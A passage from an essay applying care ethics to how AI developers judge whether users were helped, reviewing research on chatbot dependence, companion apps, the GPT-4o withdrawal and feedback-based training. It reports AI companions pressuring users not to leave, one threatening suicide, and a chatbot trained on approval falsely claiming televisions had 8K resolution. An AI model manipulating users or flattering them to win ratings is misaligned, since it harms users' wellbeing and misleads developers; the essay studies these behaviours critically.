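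Participants who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra chatting. Average loneliness fell slightly over the trial. Because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused the drop.

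In the randomized comparison of topics, people who discussed personal topics became less emotionally dependent, for the same amount of use, than people who talked about whatever they liked, though they were slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. A developer who looked only at users who confide in the assistant would therefore miss many dependent users.

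Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to test whether a month of conversation changed whom people wanted to talk to. People could choose AI, a human or both for personal issues. The share who would choose AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The share for AI rose by 11.6 points in the group with personal topics and 9.5 points in the group with free choice, but didn't rise in the group with non-personal topics.

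Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. They first asked people which partner they wanted, then assigned one at random. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human.

This may be ordinary learning. Talking to the AI raised people's opinion of its support, just as a patient may think better of a doctor after seeing him. But people who wanted a human and got the AI also shifted toward preferring AI, even though they didn't find their conversation significantly more empathic or enjoyable than people who talked to a human found theirs. So some of the later preference for AI seems to come from having used it rather than from it doing better than a person would. Shi and colleagues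 recorded only stated preferences and didn't check whom people turned to later.

### Wanting and liking

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, because people may pursue a drug that they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting also diverge when people use AI. They adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the high end it joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and acted as if it wanted to get closer to the user. At the low end it was formal and distant. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

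In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People did not rate them as more helpful, and after a month they had made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health.

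Kirk and colleagues calculate that 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Both measures are noisy, so sorting people by whether each one rose or fell will put some of them in this group by chance. The comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11 people.

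The trial measured how much participants wanted the AI mainly by their sadness at parting from it, and the schedule required them to come back, so it can't show who would have returned by choice. Sadness at parting isn't unhealthy in itself, since old friends feel it too, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. But friends usually feel better understood over time, and these participants felt less understood as the weeks went by.

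In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use the companion app Character.AI. About a year later they surveyed 439 of them again, of whom 331 still used it. People who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. Those who remained heavily engaged tended to have slightly lower well-being, which was associated with spending less time with other people in person.

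The associations are small, and surveys can't establish what caused what. Unhappy people may see fewer friends and therefore keep using the app. But whichever came first, if heavy, lasting use goes with doing slightly worse, a company can't infer from such use that users have been helped or are doing well.

Some people do return to an AI companion that helps them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' well-being. It also cites a study in which texting a companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting another person daily.

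### Companions that resist a goodbye

Software can also bring people back, or keep them from leaving, by manipulating their feelings. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps, always after a short conversation in which GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, with rates from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

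The audit doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of whom may be possessive as part of their role. Still, Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave.

De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 Americans talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The experimenters varied Jessie's reply, and everyone was free to leave after reading it.

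| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further seconds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

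Much of the extra activity came from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people were just being polite. Meta records whether a user sends another message within ten minutes, a measure that counts someone who replies "You can't stop me" as still engaged.

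In a further experiment, however, people who encountered these tactics were more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A company that cared only about retention might therefore drop the tactic of grabbing the user's arm and keep the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some companions coaxed people into talking longer, begged for love or claimed to need looking after. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants partly through their public posts about such relationships, so the study can't show how common this behavior is.

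A companion that claims to need care reverses the roles, like Noddings' parent who "lives for" her child. If a user logs in every night because her companion says it is lonely, her return is evidence that she is caring for it, or trying to. The developer cannot tell from it whether anyone has cared for her.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most ChatGPT users. Some protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people.

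Many users wrote about GPT-4o as if they had lost someone. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one who said that its warmth and understanding "changed my daily life", and another, in Japan, who had cried all morning. Fortune quotes a user who wrote that "every model can say, 'I love you,'" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that model updates and loss made up almost 17 percent of the discussion in a Reddit community for people with AI partners.

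Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model and 13 percent described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may write more dramatically for an audience, so the sample can't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found the same mixture of reasons, along with complaints about how OpenAI had handled the change.

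There is little reason to doubt that these people felt cared for. But people can grieve for a partner who controlled them as well as for a good doctor who retires. Their grief shows how much GPT-4o mattered to them, but not whether it was good for them or whether anybody cared for them. OpenAI had already admitted that in rare cases the model failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

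Dismissing the users would be equally hasty. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that theories of attachment support reading the protest as grief and not as a rational assessment of what the newer models could do. But it can be both, just as a widow can grieve and still judge correctly that her husband was kind. In one post Lai quotes, someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business said that its creativity had helped many times. Someone could check that claim by looking at the work. A post about feeling loved is just as sincere, but no sample of work would settle whether it is true.

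The August change also did harm that doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o cared about anyone. The same business owner complained of getting no notice. Manzini and colleagues, who ask what developers owe people who come to rely on an assistant, would presumably object to this either way.

### What the companies say they aim for

Three days before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. Noddings could agree with that. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it thinks this shows that ChatGPT is useful, and it hopes that the people it helps will "subscribe for the long haul".

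OpenAI therefore treats time and return differently, and its income may partly explain why. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes as for three hours, but the three hours cost OpenAI more in computing. The company therefore loses little by giving up long sessions, but it would lose income by giving up renewals. Both the carpenter and the man who can't answer his sister would renew. Advertising could make long sessions more valuable, and AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ads on its free and Go plans in the same week that it retired GPT-4o.

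In its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. It said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. But according to OpenAI, complaints from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth later directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Fortune reports that these newer models also had more guardrails to discourage the kind of relationship those people had formed.

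In the August statement, OpenAI also introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. Its example had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither lets a user say that she has been chatting for hours because nothing has helped.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its assistant, comes closer to the distinction between the carpenter and the man with the sister. It tells Claude not to try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. The aim is for people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. When people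 lean on Claude for emotional support, it may provide it while helping them find other sources.

Whether people endorse their reliance after reflecting on it is a better standard than whether they return, though it is hard to apply. Many of the people who protested for GPT-4o had reflected on their reliance and endorsed it at length. As with the old man and his neighbour, it would help to ask whether they would still endorse it if they knew how it had come about, for instance if training on approval had produced some of the warmth they missed.

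Anthropic sells subscriptions too, so it loses money when someone stops needing its product. It says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's training, but concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it. When Anthropic described how it protects users' well-being, it concentrated on conversations about suicide and self-harm and on reducing sycophancy. An assistant could do well on both while a user still depends on it too much, such as a man who consults it before every message to his sister.

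## How developers could learn whether help was received

A nurse who watches her patient's face and moves his pillow is using his response to help him. A hospital that records ten thousand patients' responses to decide how its nurses should arrange pillows may be doing something worthwhile, but it isn't looking after any one of those patients. Similarly, an AI assistant can adjust to a user during a conversation, and its developers can train it on what millions of users did. People who defend training on approval by comparing it to a mother responding to her baby's smile tend to treat these two uses of people's responses as the same.

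### Adjusting to one person and training on many

Within a conversation, the assistant can change its next reply in light of the user's last message. If the woman asks which sales she counted twice, it names them. The change affects only her conversation, and if the assistant misreads her, she can say so a moment later. Noddings and Tronto both ask for this kind of adjustment. Noddings' carer monitors her efforts through the other person's responses, and Tronto's volunteer should let the woman feed herself once it is clear that she prefers to.

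The assistant can still adjust the wrong thing. If the woman is annoyed, it might explain the problem more gently or work through a single month's sales with her, but it shouldn't decide that the sales are fine after all. Noddings' teacher does much the same with the student who cheats. She starts from what he wanted and listens to him without approving of cheating.

In training, a developer pools many people's responses and changes how the assistant treats everyone, including people who never responded. If the developer misreads a user's heart or thumbs-down, the user has no chance to explain. Still, Tronto expects institutions to find out how people received their care, and a company with millions of users has to pool responses to do that. A hospital that never did so might not notice that patients on one ward fall more often. Noddings' remark about treating someone as a data source seems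 to forbid pooling altogether, which is too strict. Care ethics better supports two narrower prohibitions. Developers shouldn't manufacture the response they are supposed to be learning from, and they shouldn't let the average response decide what a particular person needs. Meta's chatbot broke both when it said goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

Asking for thanks is a mistake in either setting. An assistant that ends with "Was I helpful?" invites the user to be kind to it, and many people will be. If the assistant instead asks "Does the March total match your bank statement now?", the answer is useful to the woman herself, and she can't easily give it out of politeness.

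Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's minister for digital affairs, blames sycophancy on collecting judgements from people one at a time. In *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025), an Oxford podcast, Tang says that individuals don't object to flattery and may give a thumbs down to an answer that challenges them. Tang would prefer to train assistants on feedback from communities. Community feedback could help when a user's colleagues can see what she can't. But communities also have false beliefs they favour, and Tang describes the approach as an active area of research without giving results.

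### Asking again once the results are known

Developers could also ask users to rate advice later, when they know how it turned out and no longer have to predict it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice at the end of a chat is partly rating her own forecast of how things will turn out. The assistant has been influencing that forecast throughout the chat, so training on the rating rewards it for making people optimistic.

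Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people suffer bad ones to collect training data. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes. In their main setting, a shop's chatbot advises customers.

1. A simulated customer who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about three models. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, but the customer can't.
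2. The customer buys one of them or walks away.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, so a buyer finds out whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. Only then does a simulated judge compare two such episodes and choose the one with the better service.

They trained one version of the chatbot on these choices and another on choices made before step 3. As training went on, the version without hindsight earned higher ratings while its customers did worse. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. The version with hindsight correctly said that none of them did.

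Liang and colleagues then tried the two versions on 200 real people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item. The benefit to the customer was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable item, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

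| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. With the first chatbot, people's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

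Shopping for a television is an easy case, however. The experimenters gave participants their requirement, and a single fact determined whether the purchase met it. People who didn't buy a television received no new information, so a customer the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable one would have stayed satisfied. The benefits for other kinds of honesty were also smaller. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the hindsight version scored 0.667 and the other version scored 0.700.

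A persuasive assistant can also influence the later judgement, because the judge remembers the conversation. The model that simulates the outcome need not see the conversation, so the assistant can't gain by distorting the simulation. But the mathematical argument for hindsight treats the customer's preferences as fixed, and a chatbot might learn to change them. It might mention before the sale that hardly anyone can see the difference between 8K and 4K, and the buyer might then forgive it. False beliefs about other people are even harder to correct, as shown by the Claude users who acted on such beliefs and still rated their conversations highly. Later approval has the same weakness as the thanks that Kittay's parents hope for, because the carer has had time to influence the person who gives it.

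The simulation can also be wrong. If the model simulating the world misses the double counting in the woman's plan, it will predict a prosperous first year, and the judge will reward the flattering answer. Real outcomes avoid this problem, but they are hard to trace to a particular answer. The woman's first year will depend on her rent and her competitors as well as on what the assistant told her. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict than hearts.

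### Looking at what people do next

Noddings looked for reception in the cared-for's own projects. Developers could do the same by checking whether a user finished what she set out to do, or managed the next project alone. In the podcast, Tang describes an AI system that does all of a student's homework as powerful but not competent. A competent teacher works at the student's speed, makes him curious and introduces him to other people who are learning the subject. A developer could test for some of this by giving students a new problem a week later, without the assistant.

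Bennett objected that a student's new energy might come from a new friend rather than from his teacher. A teacher with one student can't rule this out, but a developer can, on average, by randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant, because new friends should turn up about equally often in both groups. For example, if 1,000 volunteers use each version, a month later 40 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other might be able to write a sound business plan unaided. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred trials. The developer still wouldn't know whether the assistant had helped any particular volunteer, but it would have good evidence about which version to release.

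Finishing a project is a poor measure by itself. The woman whose plan the assistant praised may finish sooner than the one whose plan it criticized, because nothing held her up, so somebody has to check whether the work is any good. Doing the next project alone is the wrong test for the carpenter, who never wanted to learn invoicing, and for anyone who will always need help. The developer would have to ask people at the start what, if anything, they hoped to be able to do without the assistant.

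This measure would also go wrong if developers trained on it carelessly. If a company rewarded its assistant whenever users didn't repeat a question, the assistant could become so tiresome that people stopped using it.

### Asking somebody else

An accountant who read the two conversations about the business plan would see the difference within minutes, without waiting for the business to fail or even contacting the woman. Tronto allows other people to judge care when the receiver can't, and a user who doesn't know enough to spot a mistake can't judge that particular answer. In medicine, law and finance, expert raters may be the only people who can catch a dangerous answer before it does harm.

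Experts can miss things that are obvious to the people concerned. In the same podcast, Caroline Green, who co-wrote the attack on care-washing as Emmer De Albuquerque Green, describes a person who used an AI system at home. One day it helped the person remember something. On another day the person fell, and a supporter asked the system how to help them up. It said to call an ambulance. The supporter called, but none was available because emergency services were short of staff and vehicles. A clinician rating that answer from an office might well have approved of it, but the people in the room knew it hadn't helped them get the person off the floor.

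The greater danger is that experts will decide what people need as well as whether the answer was correct. A doctor might mark down a reply that accepted a patient's refusal of treatment, and a teacher might reward an assistant for steering a boy toward academic mathematics when he wants to learn a craft. Developers can reduce this risk by asking experts narrower questions. For example, an accountant could check whether a woman's business plan counts some revenue twice, while leaving her to decide whether to risk her savings on the business.

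Developers could also show the accountant's finding to the woman and ask her to rate the conversation again. If she still preferred the flatterer, they could ask her why. She might show that the accountant had misread the plan, a kind of correction that never reaches the badly run institutions Tronto describes.

### Approval as a limit or an alarm

Developers can still use hearts and thumbs. Besides training on predicted hearts, Han and colleagues suggest using them as a check before release, so that Meta could hold back any new model that seems likely to please users less. Han and colleagues would also check helpfulness, factual accuracy, safety and how well the model follows instructions, because predicted hearts mainly capture a positive tone.

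This use puts less pressure on the signal, but a strict barrier would still favour flattery. If a company tried to replace the flatterer with the honest critic, predicted hearts would fall and the barrier would block the change. It is safer to use hearts as an alarm. When they fall, somebody reads a sample of the conversations to find out why, and may discover that users are annoyed because the assistant has started finding their mistakes. A sudden rise deserves the same attention, since the assistant may only have found a new way to please users.

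The absence of complaints can be a warning too. Tang and Green's Civic AI project aims for systems that the people they affect can check, correct and switch off. Its website, *6-Pack of Care*, advises groups that share an AI helper to record every time somebody says no to it, along with the date, what it suggested, the objector's role, the reason and what changed. "If nobody has said no in months, ask why," it adds, since people may have stopped watching or stopped feeling able to object.

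In an appendix, Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted hearts, a measure of approval, only when an answer's helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores together. They expected the helpfulness score to allow a goodbye at the end of a chat but not in every reply.

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Each reply gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for hearts, weighted 0.3.

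| | Helpfulness | Hearts | Scores added | Hearts count only if helpfulness is at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest critic | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Flatterer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

When the scores are added, the flatterer's charm makes up for its lack of helpfulness, and it wins. The threshold prevents this. But if the annotators behind the helpfulness score also overlooked the double counting, they might have given the flatterer 0.7 as well. It would then pass the threshold and win by 0.76 to 0.52. The proposal, which Han and colleagues left for future work, therefore depends on how accurately helpfulness is measured.

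### Contest and repair

With all these methods, the developer chooses what to ask and what to do about the answer. Civic AI would give some of that power to the people affected. The first four of its six principles follow the phases of care that Tronto developed with Fisher. The fourth, responsiveness, corresponds to care-receiving. On the project's website, the test of responsiveness is whether affected people "can contest outcomes and force a repair".

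At a conference in Oxford in March 2026, Tang contrasted this with filing a complaint into a void and called for public logs, citizen-led evaluations, and appeals. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* describes the same principle more mildly, as responding to feedback with humility and adjustment. A company could do that only when it was convenient, but if users could force a repair, the company would have to make it even when it was expensive.

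Tronto's account of care-receiving doesn't include a power to compel anyone, and some of the things she counts as receiving care, such as the piano, couldn't use one. But she worries that carers will define other people's needs for them, and she wants institutions to have a place where people can argue about needs. The power to force a repair gives whoever must make it a reason to listen to those arguments. Noddings might find such a power foreign to caring, since she thinks that demanding a response destroys what makes it valuable. This objection is stronger for a mother and her son than for a user and a company whose engineers the user will never meet.

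Tronto spoke at the same conference, in a talk listed as "From care loop to solidarity: name the unhealth" (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Civic AI Conference*, 2026). According to the Institute's report of the day, she said that "democracy is better when it is caring" and urged people to think of AI as an institution, not a tool. If she is right, her warning signs for hospitals and schools apply to assistants too. A company that treats its users' needs as already known, or dismisses their judgement because they lack expertise, is caring badly even if its ratings are good.

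Tronto also seems to have had doubts about the project. Tang quotes her closing question, "Can Civic AI resist the demands of wealth-care?", and takes it to be about concentrated capital capturing AI. Tang responded with a deliberation among hundreds of AI agents, each representing a real person's views. The agents converged on publicly owned computing power, open-source transparency and letting people take their data elsewhere. That suggests what people might want but doesn't show whether they could get it, which was Tronto's question.

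Tang's best evidence comes from Taiwan, where scammers in 2024 were running advertisements with faked videos of trusted public figures. The organizers sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people and chose 447 by lottery to mirror the population. They deliberated in 44 online rooms while AI systems transcribed and sorted their arguments. Eighty-five percent endorsed the main recommendations, and within a year advertisements that impersonated people had fallen by 94 percent. The result is impressive, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the citizens' proposals. It also concerns rules for advertising platforms, and nobody has yet shown that a right to contest makes an assistant's advice better.

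Bad advice can be hard to challenge because the person who received it may not notice the harm. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) sets out the steps for challenging an AI system's decision. The person discovers the harm, may ask for an explanation, considers whether to object, and makes an argument. The system may offer a justification, and then someone decides who is right. Diakopoulos thinks the AI system itself shouldn't make that judgment. A successful challenge might bring a new decision, a redesigned system or compensation. But the woman whose plan the assistant praised can't take the first step because she doesn't know that anything is wrong, and she may blame the rent when the money runs short.

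But people who have discovered a harm can protect those who haven't. Tang recommends Weval, a website where communities write their own tests for AI models. Contributors have included people in Sri Lanka who wanted chatbots to understand their local context, and people concerned about chatbots that make psychosis worse. Developers can run the tests on each new model to see whether an old harm has returned. A group of shopkeepers who had lost money could contribute twenty plans that count sales twice, and a developer could refuse to release any model that praised those plans.

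Tests like these depend on who has the time and confidence to write them, and a company can ignore them or train its model to pass them without fixing the wider fault. Tang and Green admit that the instructions they provide for AI helpers "can only ask", so a group has to use the software's settings to block anything that must never happen, and keep control of the off switch. Most users of a commercial assistant can switch it off only for themselves. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the institute is working with FamTech.org, an American technology hub for the care economy, on minimum standards for AI in caregiving that people could hold companies to. Until such standards can be enforced, companies can decide which complaints lead to a repair.

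### The privacy cost of checking

A heart reveals fairly little about the person who gives it. To check the business plan a week later, the developer has to know whose plan it is, keep the earlier conversation, and look at a document that describes the woman's savings. Following up with the man who consults an assistant about his sister would be more intrusive, because the developer would have to find out how the sister took his message, and she never agreed to take part.

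Noddings' objection to treating people as data sources applies to well-meant follow-up too. Users who know a company will check on them may also confide less, which would make the assistant less useful to those with the most to hide.

In the podcast, Tang proposes selective disclosure for people who report harm. A digital signature could confirm, for example, that a report comes from a resident of a certain country aged between 18 and 50, and disclose nothing else. Tang argues that vulnerable people won't describe what happened to them if they have to sign their names. Selective disclosure suits a report that an assistant gave bad advice about a common medicine. It would do less for the woman, because a plan for a bakery on a particular street identifies its owner even if the signature hides her name.

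Developers can avoid much of the loss of privacy. They can use simulated consequences, which expose no user's affairs, and ask experts to rate an assistant's answers to invented plans with planted mistakes. When they need real outcomes, a few thousand volunteers may be enough, as in the example of the two groups of 1,000. They may not need to see the document either. If the woman had agreed beforehand, a program on her own computer could check whether the plan still counts any sale twice and send back only a yes or a no.

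Following up is too much trouble for a missing chart label, because the user can see whether the label is there. It is easiest to justify when bad advice could do lasting damage and the user is unlikely to notice the problem.

### The business plan under each method

The flatterer won the woman's thanks, while the honest critic annoyed her but got her to correct the plan a week later.

| Method | Would it tell the two versions apart? | When? |
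|---|---|---|
| Adjusting during the chat | Only if the assistant got her to check the figures, since her mood points the wrong way | Before she leaves |
| Judgement after simulated consequences | Yes, if the simulation catches the double counting | During training |
| Her own later rating | Probably, but only once she learns what was wrong with the praised plan | After months, or never |
| Checking whether she corrected the plan | Yes | After a week |
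| Seeing whether she can write the next plan alone | Perhaps, if the honest critic taught her what to look for | After a year |
| An accountant's reading | Yes | The same day |
| Hearts as an alarm | Not by themselves, and a fall in hearts would cast suspicion on the critic | Within days |
| Hearts only above a helpfulness threshold | Yes, if the helpfulness score reflects the mistake | During training |
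| Contest and repair | Yes, once she or somebody like her discovers the loss | After months, then before each new release |

The accountant can give a clear verdict within a day, but she judges only the answer. If the annoyed woman had closed the chat and kept her old plan, the accountant would still have given the honest critic the same good mark. Checking the plan a week later is slower, but it shows that the woman used the correction. A developer that cared about both the quality of the answer and its use would pay accountants to read a few hundred conversations from volunteers and then look at those volunteers' plans.

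Once the accountant found the double counting in the praised plan, the developer would know about an error that could cost the woman her savings. Waiting a week to see whether she noticed would be wrong, so the developer would have to tell her. That would spoil the measurement and give her the help she had asked for.
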